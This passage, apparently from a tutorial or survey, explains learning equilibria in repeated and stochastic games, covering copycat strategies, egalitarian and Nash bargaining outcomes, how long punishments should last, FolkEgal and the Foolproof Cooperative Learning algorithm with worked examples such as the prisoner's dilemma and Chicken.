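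Part of the conflict comes from the theorem's demanding target. If the distorted payoffs were real, the highest total would leave player 2 with 0. Player 2 could secure 0.2 by always defecting, so it would have a reason to abandon F even under perfect monitoring. Brafman and Tennenholtz deal with this problem through side payments, which the theorem doesn't allow.

But distorting payoffs can also benefit a player in games where the outcome with the highest total is better for everyone than punishment. Suppose two players get nothing unless they choose the same action. If both choose A, player 1 gets 0.5 and player 2 gets 0.6. If both choose B, they get 0.6 and 0.4. A has the highest total, 1.1, but player 1 prefers B. If player 1 runs F with 0.9 in place of its 0.6, the total for B becomes 1.3 and F leads both players to B. Their minimax payoffs are only about 0.27 and 0.24, so both players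 do better at either outcome than under punishment. An algorithm with access to player 1's real payoffs could enforce A, but F cannot detect the exaggeration.

Missing information can prevent players from choosing what is best for the group even when nobody is selfish. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* gives a three-player example in which player 3 is faulty and always repeats one action. Player 1 then gets 0 from action A and 0.1 from action B, whatever player 2 does. In one version of the game, A lets player 2 earn 0.9, so A is better for the group. In another version, player 2 gets nothing from the same joint action, so B is better. Player 1 observes the same payoffs in both versions, so no completely uncoupled algorithm can choose correctly in both.

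### Payoffs that nobody else can check

In both impossibility proofs, the deviator behaves exactly as an honest player with different payoffs would. The other player can't tell them apart, so its algorithm, which has to respond correctly to the honest player, responds the same way to the deviator. A statistical test of the deviator's actions wouldn't expose it, because the common algorithm would choose the same actions if the player had those different payoffs. Perfect monitoring prevents this deception because the other player can see the real payoffs.

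Players also have no reason to deceive each other if they always receive identical payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that these common-interest games have an efficient learning equilibrium even when each player sees only its own action and payoff. Both players choose actions at random for long enough to try every joint action with high probability. Each remembers the best payoff so far and the action it played when it first received that payoff. Since their payoffs are identical, they remember actions from the same round, and repeating those actions gives both players the best payoff in the game. If each has 10 actions, about 920 random rounds give a 99% chance of trying all 100 joint actions.

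### How symmetry replaces monitoring

In a symmetric two-player game, a player that has learned its own payoff table also knows its opponent's, even when their interests differ. Let u(i, j) be a player's payoff when it plays i and its opponent plays j. The opponent's payoff in that round is u(j, i), which is what the player would get if they swapped actions. In the prisoner's dilemma with prison sentences, for example, a player that gets −3 for cooperating against a defector can infer that its opponent would get −3 if the roles were reversed. G1 and G2 are not symmetric, so player 2's payoffs can change while player 1's stay the same.

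In 2005, Brafman and Tennenholtz used this property to construct an efficient learning equilibrium, one with the highest total payoff that an equilibrium allows, for two-player symmetric games under imperfect monitoring. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Learning Equilibrium in Resource Selection Games*, note that the result extends to more players only if every group of players has a private channel for coordinating its actions. Such a channel lets several players randomise together while punishing a deviator, so that the deviator can't foresee their moves.

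#### Copying without seeing any payoffs

In some symmetric games, a player can manage without observing payoffs. Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Playing Games Without Observing Payoffs*, considered a player who sees only actions, facing an opponent who knows the whole game. Simple imitation, the obvious approach, can fail badly. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that copies its opponent's last move can lose every round, because the opponent can predict its next move.

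Their copycat strategy instead tries to make each pair of actions (i, j) occur as often as its mirror image (j, i). Before each round, it constructs a pretend game in which playing i against j scores the number of times (j, i) has occurred minus the number of times (i, j) has. It then plays that game's minimax strategy. If the copycat played rock against paper in the first round, the pretend game now gives 1 for paper against rock, −1 for rock against paper and 0 for everything else. The copycat therefore plays paper or scissors next, neither of which can increase the imbalance.

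If the real game is zero-sum, mirrored outcomes cancel, so a balanced record means an average payoff near 0. Feldman's *A Prescriptive Approach for Playing Games* shows that with n actions and T rounds, the copycat's expected average payoff is at least −n/√(2T) times the largest payoff in the game. With three actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, its expected average loss is at most about 0.021 per round. In symmetric games that aren't zero-sum, the copycat strategy gives both players nearly equal average payoffs.

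This is enough to support cooperation. Let (i, j) be a joint action with the highest total payoff. The informed player alternates between i and j, and the uninformed player copies its opponent's previous move. After the first round, they alternate between (i, j) and (j, i), and each averages half the highest total. If the informed player breaks the alternation, the uninformed player switches to the copycat strategy. The two players then receive nearly equal payoffs, which can't add up to more than the highest total, so the informed player can't get noticeably more than half of that total. It also can't gain by alternating between a different pair of actions, because it would get half of a total that is no higher.

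If the uninformed player deviates, the informed player holds it to its minimax payoff. In a symmetric two-player game, half the highest total payoff is at least as large as the minimax payoff, because each player gets at least that much when both play safe. No side payments are needed. The arrangement is a learning equilibrium up to a small tolerance ε, although the copycat only removes the gain from deviating and may not leave the deviator worse off.

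Ablin and Cohen (2025), in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, extended copying to symmetric zero-sum games with changing states. In these games, swapping the two players' actions in any state reverses the sign of the immediate payoff, but may change which state comes next. The learner sees the states and actions but doesn't know the payoffs or the transition rule. It copies its opponent separately in each state. With n actions, S states and H steps per stage, the expected size of its total payoff after T stages is at most proportional to n√(TSH), so its average payoff per stage approaches 0. They also extended the result to games that aren't zero-sum.

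They found that a seemingly broader definition of symmetry covers fewer games. It requires only that swapping the players' whole strategies, including strategies that depend on the stage's history, reverses the expected payoff of the stage. But once the players choose different actions in such a game, nothing they do afterwards can affect the expected remaining payoff. These definitions swap strategies without relabelling the states, so they don't capture the symmetry of a game like the grid dilemma, where swapping roles also means swapping places.

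#### Shared roads and other resources

With more than two players, a game's structure can sometimes take the place of private channels. In the games that Ashlagi and colleagues studied, each player chooses one resource, such as a road. A resource's cost depends only on how many players choose it and never falls as that number rises. Each player sees everyone's choices but only its own cost. All users of a resource incur the same cost, so a player can learn the others' cost by using that resource too.

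Their algorithm begins with a fixed schedule that lets every player try each resource with every possible number of other players using it. The players then adopt the assignment with the lowest total cost and rotate through its positions, so that they all have the same average cost. If one player deviates, the others first learn any costs they still need, choosing partly at random so that the deviator can't keep blocking them. They then play a Nash equilibrium of the game without the deviator. Whatever the deviator chooses, its cost is at least as high as that of the worst-off player in an equilibrium of the full game.

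For example, suppose that three drivers choose between two roads. On road 1, each driver's delay is 2, 4 or 6 when one, two or three drivers use it. On road 2, the delay is 5 for a single driver and 8 each for two. The total delay is lowest, at 13, when two drivers take road 1 and one takes road 2, and rotating these positions gives each driver an average delay of 4.33. If one driver deviates, the other two stay on road 1. The deviator's delay is then 5 on road 2 or 6 on road 1, both worse than the 4.33 it would average by complying.

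This method relies on every player being able to try every resource. In an asymmetric congestion game, players have different options, so one of them may never observe the cost of a resource that only the others can use. Tennenholtz and Zohar (2009), in *Learning Equilibria in Repeated Congestion Games*, found that some such games have no learning equilibrium, not even an inefficient one. This is a stronger negative result than the one for G1 and G2, which still had a stable but poor outcome.

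The guarantees therefore depend on what the players can observe:

- **All actions and all payoffs:** every class of two-player matrix games has an efficient learning equilibrium, and side payments make the highest total possible. The result for the highest total extends to stochastic games if the players know the mixing time.
- **All actions, but only one's own payoff:** there is no general guarantee. Cooperative equilibria exist for two-player symmetric games and for games of choosing a shared resource.
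- **All actions, with one player seeing no payoffs:** two-player symmetric matrix games still allow the highest total, up to a small tolerance, if the other player knows the game.
- **Only one's own actions and payoffs:** common-interest games have an efficient learning equilibrium, but no algorithm can reach the highest total in every interdependent game without giving some player a reason to switch.

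## Choosing the cooperative outcome and the length of punishment

To cooperate, even players who know every payoff in a game must agree on one of the many outcomes the folk theorem allows and choose a punishment that makes defection unprofitable. A learning algorithm must do the same in a game it learns only by playing, but the reasoning is easier to follow when the players know the game from the start.

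### Total, product or minimum

Jacq and colleagues call a joint strategy cooperative if it maximises a single function of all the players' returns. The usual choices are their total, product and minimum, which can lead to very different outcomes.

One of the grid games that Munoz de Cote and Littman designed shows how different. Each move costs 10 and reaching a goal earns 100. Player A has a goal nearby, but can reach it only if player B cooperates. Both players also have goals further to the left, where B can arrive first if it wants to. Each player can secure 0 by standing still, and neither can secure more. Two arrangements matter:

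| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B lets A take the near goal | 85 | −10 | 75 |
| Both go left, and B hangs back one square so that they arrive together | 32.13 | 42.13 | 74.26 |

The first arrangement has the higher total, but B would do better by standing still. To get the highest minimum, the players use the first arrangement in about one stage out of ten and the second in the rest, which gives each of them 37.2. Maximising the product gives almost the same mixture, with 37.4 for A and 36.9 for B.

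Munoz de Cote and Littman compare outcomes by each player's advantage, which is its payoff minus its minimax payoff. The egalitarian point maximizes the minimum advantage, and the Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the advantages. If we double all of A's payoffs, the egalitarian point moves, but the Nash bargaining solution is still the same mixture. The egalitarian point therefore makes sense only if the players' payoffs are comparable.

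### Taking turns in a symmetric game

Jacq and colleagues prove that players in a symmetric game don't have to choose between these measures, because they can share the highest total equally by taking turns.

Each player has a role in a joint plan with the highest total return per stage, S. After every stage, the players pass their roles along a cycle. With three players, for example, player 1 takes over from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. The cycle has to include everyone, because if only players 1 and 2 swapped, player 3 would keep the same role forever.

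The game is symmetric, so a role's payoff doesn't depend on who fills it, and the total is S in every stage. After N stages, each of the N players has filled every role once, so each averages S/N per stage.

No other arrangement can give the worst-off player more. If one did, all N players would average more than S/N, and their averages would add up to more than S. This is impossible because no stage has an expected total above S. Taking turns therefore achieves both the highest minimum and the highest total. It also achieves the highest product of advantages, because numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

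Jacq and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an altered prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10 instead of 0 and the other payoffs are unchanged. The players' total payoff is −2 if both cooperate, −4 if both defect and 7 if only one defects. They therefore do best by taking turns defecting, so that each alternates between −3 and 10 and averages 3.5. If both always chose the action called "cooperate", they would get −1 each.

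If the same player took the −3 every time, the total would still be 7, but that player could get −2 by always defecting. Taking turns never leaves anyone below the minimax payoff, however many players there are. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) proves that every player gets at least its minimax payoff in any Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric game, the equilibrium total is therefore at least N times the players' common minimax payoff, and S is at least as high.

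### How many stages of punishment

Let Vc be a player's average payoff per stage when everyone cooperates. Let Vd be its payoff in a stage where it defects while the others still cooperate, and let Vr be its minimax payoff, which the others hold it to when they retaliate. Suppose they retaliate for K stages after a defection and then return to the plan. A player who defects at every opportunity gets Vd once, then Vr K times, and so on. This is no better than cooperating if

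(Vd + K·Vr) / (K + 1) ≤ Vc,

which rearranges to K(Vc − Vr) ≥ Vd − Vc. The right-hand side is the gain from one defection, and Vc − Vr is the loss in each stage of punishment. The smallest sufficient punishment length is therefore

K = ⌈(Vd − Vc) / (Vc − Vr)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Jacq and colleagues apply this to the prisoner's dilemma and to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both go straight, they crash and get 0. A player punishes by going straight, and the other's best reply is to swerve and accept 1.

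| | Vd | Vc | Vr | K from the formula | Defector's average if K = 1 | Defector's average if K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −4/3 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5/3 |

With one stage of punishment, defection yields the same payoff as cooperation in both games. That satisfies the equilibrium condition, which only rules out gains, but it gives a selfish learner no reason to prefer cooperation. With two stages, defection yields −4/3 instead of −1 in the dilemma, and 5/3 instead of 2 in Chicken. In their experiments, Jacq and colleagues punished for one stage more than the formula gives, and found that this made their algorithm significantly more robust to selfish learners.

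The extra stage matters even more if the learner discounts future payoffs. In the dilemma, a defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each stage of punishment. One stage cannot deter a player with a discount factor γ below 1, because the later loss is worth less than the immediate gain. Two stages are enough if γ + γ² is at least 1, which requires γ of about 0.62 or more. Three stages lower the threshold to about 0.54, and endless punishment lowers it to 0.5.

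DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, put the safety margin into the condition itself. They use it in an algorithm that adapts to several kinds of opponent. A target that gives the other player an average of u is ε-enforceable if

K·u ≥ K·μ + r + ε,

where μ is that player's minimax payoff and r is the most it can gain in one round by departing from the plan. If ε is 0 and r equals Vd − Vc, this is the same condition as before. In the dilemma it becomes K ≥ 1 + ε, so a single round of punishment fails for any positive margin, while two rounds allow a margin of up to 1.

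DiGiovanni and Tewari fix K in advance rather than calculating it, and ask which targets a punishment of that length can enforce. If a player's punishments are too short to enforce a target, it has to offer its opponent more. In the dilemma with a K of 1 and a margin of 0.1, for example, the opponent must average at least −0.9, more than the −1 it gets from mutual cooperation. The player could arrange this by letting the opponent defect unpunished in one round out of ten, but the player's own average would then be −1.2.

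Their condition also works when players take turns, because it compares a defector's payoff with what the plan gives it in the same round. In the altered dilemma, the temptation is greatest for the player whose turn it is to accept −3. Defecting gives that player −2, a gain of 1, but one stage of punishment is more than enough to deter this, because the player then gets −2 instead of 10 in the next stage. Chicken needs no punishment if the players take turns going straight, since whoever breaks the pattern loses 1 immediately. This plan averages 2 each, the same as if both always swerve, so players who care only about the average still need a shared rule for choosing between the two.

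The formula breaks down when Vc equals Vr, as in rock-paper-scissors. The players' payoffs always sum to 0, so every plan has the highest total, including one in which both players always choose rock. Under that plan, a player who switches to paper gains 1. The other player retaliates by playing at random, which holds the defector to an average of 0, the same as it would have got by complying. A player who defects again after every K stages of retaliation therefore averages 1/(K + 1) per stage, which is above 0 for any finite K, so the punishment would have to last forever. As Jacq and colleagues point out, this does no harm to the cooperative goal, because endless random play also gives both players an average of 0. When Vc is only slightly above Vr, K is finite but can be very large. If a defection gains 1 and each stage of punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 0.01, it takes 100 stages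 to cancel the gain.

### Finite punishment, grim trigger and tit-for-tat

Grim trigger avoids this calculation by punishing forever, but permanent punishment can also hurt the punisher. Burkov and Chaib-draa give an example in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Two grim-trigger players are in a Nash equilibrium, since the threat of punishment deters both from defecting. But once one has defected, the other gets −2 by punishing and −1 by continuing to cooperate. It would therefore rather cooperate, and a player who expects this can defect without fear of punishment.

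Game theorists therefore often require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain in equilibrium after every history, including a defection. Finite punishment can meet this requirement when players care about their long-run average payoff. The punisher loses something in each of the K stages, but a loss in finitely many stages doesn't change the average. It does lower the payoff of a punisher that discounts the future, so the argument doesn't directly apply to that case.

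Another solution is to punish by playing a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, as in the version of the folk theorem in *Test-then-Punish* (2026). Each player is then making its best reply, so nobody gains by ending the punishment alone. In some games, however, every such equilibrium gives the defector more than its minimax payoff, so a finite punishment has to last longer than a minimax punishment would.

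The cost to the punisher disappears from the average only if the defector eventually stops. A player who always defects in the dilemma gets one free defection each time the punishment ends. This table compares the three approaches when player 1 punishes and player 2 defects:

| Player 1's punishment | Player 1's average if player 2 always defects | If player 2 returns to cooperating |
|---|---|---|
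| Grim trigger | −2 | Player 1 keeps defecting |
| Tit-for-tat | −2 | Mutual cooperation resumes after player 2 gets −3 once |
| Two stages, then a return to cooperation | −7/3 | Mutual cooperation resumes after the two stages |

With finite punishment, player 1 averages −7/3, below its minimax payoff of −2. In general, its average falls short of −2 by 1/(K + 1), so a longer punishment protects it better against an opponent who never reforms, but it also delays the return to cooperation if the opponent does reform.

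Tit-for-tat seems to do well on both counts. It can deter defection with a single round of punishment, because a defector has to accept −3 before cooperation resumes. Under minimax punishment, by contrast, the punished player can defect as well and get −2. But after a single defection, two tit-for-tat players each keep copying the other's last move, so they take turns defecting and average −1.5. With a fixed punishment length K, both players know when the punishment ends and return to the plan together.

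Being able to return to cooperation matters particularly for learners, because a selfish learner has to try defecting before it can find out that defection leaves it worse off. Against grim trigger, its first defection ends cooperation forever. From then on it gets −2 for defecting and −3 for cooperating, so it learns to defect. Jacq and colleagues chose finite punishments so that selfish learners could explore defection and still learn to cooperate.

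Grim trigger also permanently punishes a player for testing what kind of opponent it faces. DiGiovanni and Tewari note that when an opponent in the dilemma may be using either grim trigger or unconditional cooperation, a player can't be sure of getting the best result, because the one defection that would tell the two apart ends cooperation with grim trigger. If the opponent's punishments are finite, the same test doesn't lower the player's long-run average payoff.

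### Computing an equilibrium when the game is known

Duke University's lecture slides *repeated games* give a simple method for two-player matrix games. The method first computes each player's minimax payoff by solving two zero-sum games, which linear programming does quickly. It then finds a combination of outcomes that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs. The players rotate through these outcomes, and if one deviates, the other punishes it forever.

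Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, had already developed a more elaborate method. According to the Duke slides, it finds a "nicer" equilibrium that is also subgame-perfect. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, and the resulting strategies need only finite memory. No comparably fast method was available for one-shot games. Repetition makes the problem easier because players can enforce a good outcome with threats, even if they aren't all making a best reply in each round.

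We can find the outcome geometrically by plotting each joint action as a point, with player 1's payoff on one axis and player 2's on the other. The players can reach any pair of average payoffs inside the polygon around these points by alternating between joint actions. In the altered dilemma, the polygon's upper edge runs from (−3, 10) to (10, −3), and the egalitarian point is the midpoint of that edge, (3.5, 3.5).

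In a stochastic game, plotting every strategy is hopeless. A fixed strategy chooses an action for each state, so with 5 actions and 20 states, each player has about 95 trillion strategies even without randomising. Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm, FolkEgal, finds the egalitarian point of a two-player game without listing them:

1. It solves two zero-sum stochastic games to find each player's minimax payoff and the strategy that holds the player to it.
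2. It then treats the two players as a single decision-maker whose reward is w times player 1's reward plus 1 − w times player 2's. For any fixed w, this is a Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.
3. With w = 1 it gets the best plan for player 1, and with w = 0 the best plan for player 2. If player 1's advantage is no larger than player 2's even under player 1's best plan, that plan is the egalitarian point. The same applies with the players reversed.
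4. Otherwise, it chooses the w at which the two plans have equal weighted value and solves the decision process again. If this produces a better plan, the new plan replaces whichever of the old ones favours the same player, and the search continues. If not, the right mixture of the two current plans gives both players the same advantage, and this is the egalitarian point.
5. Finally, it adds punishments to enforce the plan. If the smaller advantage is almost zero, as in rock-paper-scissors, there is nothing to enforce and each player just defends itself.

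Each repetition of step 4 at least halves the area in which a better plan could lie. Munoz de Cote and Littman show that reaching an accuracy of ε takes at most about log₂(2A/ε²) repetitions, where A is the initial area. If A is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, that means solving at most about 21 decision processes.

In a grid version of Chicken, where both players prefer the central path, FolkEgal achieved a higher minimum payoff and a higher total than an algorithm that looks for a correlated equilibrium in each state. In such an equilibrium, the players coordinate their random choices so that neither wants to depart from them. The correlated-equilibrium algorithm doesn't use threats about later stages. It always gave the central path to the same player, who got 88.3 while the other got 43.7. With FolkEgal, the players took turns going through the centre first, and whoever got ahead waited beside the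 goal for the other. Each player got 83.6.

If the game is symmetric, the theorem about taking turns makes the search in step 4 unnecessary. The players solve one decision process with equal weights and rotate through the roles in the resulting plan. This also works with more than two players, although the punishments can then be hard to compute.

*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that even approximating the minimax payoff is NP-hard in three-player matrix games, including symmetric ones. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The proof uses the problem of colouring a map's regions with three colours so that no neighbours match. Two players try to punish the third by each naming a region and a colour, and the third player tries to guess the region that one of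 them named. The third player wins 1 if it guesses correctly, or if the punishers contradict each other by giving one region two colours or neighbouring regions the same colour. If a valid colouring of the n regions exists, the punishers can hold the third player to 1/n by choosing regions at random and taking the colours from that colouring. If no valid colouring exists, they sometimes contradict each other, and the third player can get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Computing the minimax payoff accurately would therefore show whether the map has a valid colouring.

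The problem remains even without minimax punishments. Borgs and colleagues also prove that an efficient method for finding even one equilibrium in repeated games with three or more players could be used to find equilibria efficiently in two-player one-shot games. Theorists doubt that this can be done. If they are right, Borgs and colleagues conclude, no efficient algorithm for playing all such repeated games can always be a best reply to copies of itself. This limits what a learning equilibrium can achieve across a very broad class of games.

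The difficulty depends on the punishers randomising independently. In the colouring game, two punishers who share a random number can name the same region and the same colour every time, so they never contradict each other and hold the third player to 1/n whether or not the map has a valid colouring. In general, linear programming can find such coordinated punishments in polynomial time, and *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) uses them to compute approximate subgame-perfect equilibria efficiently. Jacq and colleagues let their players share information when retaliating, so those players can coordinate in this way.

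## Learning to cooperate and to punish in an unknown game

Players who must learn a game's payoffs by playing it face two problems that don't arise when the payoffs are known. They need to explore without letting anyone disguise defection as exploration, and they may have to punish a defector before they know which actions hurt it. Brafman and Tennenholtz solved both problems for matrix games. Jacq and colleagues later built Foolproof Cooperative Learning (FCL) for symmetric games with changing states.

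### Exploring in a fixed order

For two players with k actions each, Brafman and Tennenholtz prescribe every round of the exploration. Player 1 plays each of its actions k times in a row, while player 2 cycles through its k actions. After k² rounds they have played every joint action once, and perfect monitoring lets both players see the complete payoff table. This takes four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 rounds in a game with ten actions per player. Because the schedule fixes every move, each player can detect the other's deviation at once.

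Both players then use the same selection rule to compute a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and play it from then on. If they aim for the highest total payoff instead, they compute the best joint action, both minimax payoffs and a side payment. In the altered dilemma from the previous section, the best joint action gives one player 10 and the other −3. A side payment of 6.5 leaves each with 3.5, the same as they would average by taking turns.

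Brafman and Tennenholtz print a payment equal to half of the players' combined gain over their minimax payoffs, which isn't always enough. Suppose the best joint action gives one player 10 more than its minimax payoff and the other 8 less. Half of the combined gain is 1, so the second player would still be 7 below its minimax payoff and would refuse. A payment of 9 leaves each player 1 above its minimax payoff, and they evidently intended this kind of equal split.

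### Punishing without a payoff table

If one player deviates in the first round, the other has no payoff table from which to compute a minimax punishment. Brafman and Tennenholtz's punisher optimistically assumes that every joint action it hasn't yet seen gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff. It plays the minimax strategy for the resulting table, and replaces each assumed payoff with the real one when that joint action first occurs. The method is a version of R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz had developed for learning in unknown environments.

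If 3 is added to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs run from 0 to 3 and the minimax payoff is 1. Player 2 defects in every round. Player 1 starts with a table in which player 2 always gets 0, so both of player 1's actions look equally harsh. If player 1 cooperates first, player 2 gets 3, and player 1 corrects that entry. Defecting now looks harsher, because both of its entries are still 0. Player 1 defects, sees player 2 get 1, and corrects that entry too. In the corrected table, player 2 can get at most 1 if player 1 defects but 3 if player 1 cooperates, so player 1 keeps defecting. It has found the right punishment after two rounds, without seeing the other two payoffs.

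This works quickly in any matrix game because the imagined table never gives the deviator more than the real one does, so the minimax payoff in the imagined table is no higher than the true one. A deviator can average more than its true minimax payoff only if play reaches joint actions for which the guess was too low, and the punisher corrects each of those guesses the first time the joint action occurs. The table has k² entries, so there can be at most k² corrections. The deviator could prevent corrections by avoiding new joint actions, but then it would average no more than its minimax payoff.

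A pessimistic guess about untried actions could keep the punisher from finding a harsher punishment. If the punisher assumed that untried actions gave the deviator 3, an action known to hold the deviator to 2 would look best. The punisher might then never discover another action that holds the deviator to 1.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof uses this argument to derive a polynomial time limit, but the limit is very loose. For the dilemma above and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof divides the punishment into blocks of about 373 million rounds. In each block, with high probability, the punisher either keeps the deviator's payoff low or learns a new entry. In the example, the punisher learned a new entry in each of the first two rounds.

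### The extension to stochastic games

In a stochastic game, trying each joint action once is not enough, because chance may affect which state comes next and the players have to estimate the probabilities. Brafman and Tennenholtz's extension therefore replaces the fixed schedule with longer phases of learning:

1. The players learn the joint strategy with the highest total reward. They share this goal, so they can use an algorithm for common-interest games.
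2. They use R-max to learn how much each player can secure when the other tries to minimise its reward, first for player 1 and then for player 2.
3. They follow the joint strategy from the first phase, with side payments that leave each player better off than under punishment.
4. If a player deviates at any point, the other plays to minimise the deviator's average reward.

The theorem requires perfect monitoring and side payments, and players must know the mixing time in advance. The mixing time is the number of steps before the average reward settles. R-max takes a number of steps as an input and learns a strategy that does well within that time. If the number is too small, R-max may miss strategies that take longer to do well. Players who don't know the mixing time can try larger and larger guesses, which Brafman and Tennenholtz call a standard but imperfect solution.

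They also discuss games with more than two players. If the punishers can communicate, they can act as a single player and the argument still holds. Without communication, it holds only for games in which a punishment without randomising is harsh enough. The payoff table also grows exponentially with the number of players. Six players with ten actions each have a million joint actions to try.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, knew of no other work on which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, and noted that some game theorists had explicitly rejected the approach. Shoham and his colleagues considered it legitimate but doubted its usefulness in complex games, where players can't consider every available strategy. In their view, an equilibrium is more informative when players repeat a simple game many times.

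### The value tables of Foolproof Cooperative Learning

FCL needs neither side payments nor the mixing time. It applies to symmetric games, where players can share the highest total equally by taking turns, and it uses Q-learning instead of building a model of the game. However, it lacks the speed guarantee that Brafman and Tennenholtz required.

An FCL player keeps values for each state s and joint action a, in 2N + 1 separate tables for a game with N players:

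- **Qᶜ(s, a)** estimates the total return of all players if they play a now and cooperate as well as possible afterwards.
- **Qʳⱼ(s, a)**, one table for each player j, estimates j's return if the players choose a now and the others then punish j while it defends itself.
- **Qᵈⱼ(s, a)**, again one for each player j, estimates j's return if the players choose a now and j then does the best it can for itself while the others keep cooperating.

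Each player needs five tables in a two-player game and seven in a three-player game. In practice a player never has to punish itself, so the algorithm updates only the 2N − 1 tables that concern cooperation and the other players.

Q-learning can learn about one way of playing from experience of another. Each step of play, whether cooperative or not, can therefore improve the tables for cooperation, punishment and defection together. All the updates follow the Q-learning rule, but they differ in the reward and in the value of the next state, s′:

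| Table | Reward | Value of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Qᶜ | r₁ + … + r_N | The highest value of Qᶜ in s′ over all joint actions |
| Qʳⱼ | rⱼ | The lowest expected value of Qʳⱼ to which the others can hold j in s′ when j makes its best reply |
| Qᵈⱼ | rⱼ | The highest value of Qᵈⱼ that j can reach in s′ while the others play their parts in the best joint action according to Qᶜ |

In the published equations, the punishment update uses rᵢ, the learner's own reward, and the defection update uses the sum of all players' rewards. Neither matches the text, where Jacq and colleagues describe both tables as estimates of player j's payoff. Both updates should evidently use rⱼ, as in the longer listing of the algorithm in Jacq and colleagues' 2019 preprint.

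A player who followed the printed punishment update would try to minimise its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would punish by cooperating, because it can get at most −1 by cooperating but might get 0 by defecting.

The published punishment update also has the maximum and minimum in the wrong order. It lets the punishers choose their strategy after j has chosen its action, which would give j a value of −1 in rock-paper-scissors instead of 0. In the preprint, the punishers must choose their probabilities first.

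The punishment table adapts minimax-Q, an algorithm that Michael Littman proposed in 1994 for zero-sum games. A minimax-Q learner chooses the strategy that maximizes its own payoff against the most harmful opponent, while FCL's punishers choose the one that minimizes the deviator's payoff. Both solve a linear program to find the value of a state, and Jacq and colleagues considered this step the main obstacle to replacing the tables with neural networks. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), minimax-Q converges if the players try every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do.

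### What an FCL player does at each step

An FCL player keeps a counter for every other player, which records how much punishment that player still has to come. At each step, player i does the following:

1. If all counters are at 0 and the shared schedule calls for exploration, it chooses an action uniformly at random.
2. If all counters are at 0 and the schedule doesn't call for exploration, it plays its part in the best joint action according to Qᶜ.
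3. If player j's counter is above 0, it plays its part in the joint strategy that minimises j's best payoff according to Qʳⱼ.
4. It observes the new state and everyone's actions and rewards, and updates its tables.
5. If the step was not an exploration and player j failed to play its part in the best joint action, it computes the punishment length Kⱼ from the formula in the previous section and adds it to j's counter.

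In that formula, the cooperative payoff is the highest value of Qᶜ divided by N, and the other two tables give the defector's payoff and the minimax payoff. All three payoffs should refer to the start of a stage, because K counts whole stages. The preprint instead takes them from the state the players have just reached and lowers the counter at every step. This makes no difference in a matrix game, but it does on a grid.

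#### Rotating the roles

After each stage, the players exchange roles in an agreed cycle. In the altered dilemma, Qᶜ gives a total of 7 to both joint actions in which only one player defects. The players need the same rule for breaking this tie, or they might both defect.

In a grid game, a role also includes a starting cell. When two players swap roles but start from their usual cells, each has to look up the action for the mirror image of the current state and then reverse left and right. Neither version of the algorithm states this step explicitly.

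FCL players must also agree on what counts as cooperation while they are still learning. They observe the same events, so if they start with identical tables and use the same learning rates, their versions of Qᶜ stay identical, and they expect the same joint action even when Qᶜ is still wrong. Jacq and colleagues allow arbitrary initial tables, but players who start with different ones could mistake each other's cooperation for defection.

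#### Exploring on a shared schedule

Random exploration would normally look like defection. FCL players avoid this by using a shared seed to generate the same sequence of pseudo-random numbers Xₜ between 0 and 1. They explore at time t if Xₜ < εdᵗ, where ε sets the initial amount of exploration and d < 1 makes it decline. Both versions of the paper print this inequality reversed, as Xₜ > εdᵗ, which would make exploration more frequent over time, although it should become rare according to the preprint.

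The seed determines when the players explore, but each player draws its own random action. Players don't count actions in exploration steps as defections, so a player who knows the schedule can gain slightly by deviating in those steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a partner who acts at random yields −1 on average, while acting at random too yields −1.5. The gain disappears from the long-run average as exploration becomes rarer.

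For matrix games, Jacq and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and d to 0.9. The probability of exploring is then 45% in the first round, 17% in the tenth and below 1% from the 38th onwards. These probabilities sum to 4.5 over all rounds, so the players can expect to explore only four or five times, but convergence requires them to explore forever. A probability that falls in proportion to 1/t would satisfy both requirements, because its sum is infinite.

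### One run in the prisoner's dilemma

In the dilemma with prison sentences, a stage is a single round and the payoffs don't vary. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose player 1 records each payoff in full the first time it sees it. The formula gives a punishment length of 1, and player 1 adds the extra stage that Jacq and colleagues used in their experiments. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

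| Round | Player 1's mode | Player 1, player 2 | Payoffs | Player 2's counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explore | D, C | 0, −3 | 0 |
| 2 | Explore | C, C | −1, −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Explore | D, D | −2, −2 | 0 |
| 4 | Explore | C, D | −3, 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | C, C | −1, −1 | 0 |
| 6 | Cooperate | C, D | −3, 0 | 2 |
| 7 | Punish | D, D | −2, −2 | 1 |
| 8 | Punish | D, D | −2, −2 | 0 |
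| 9 | Cooperate | C, C | −1, −1 | 0 |

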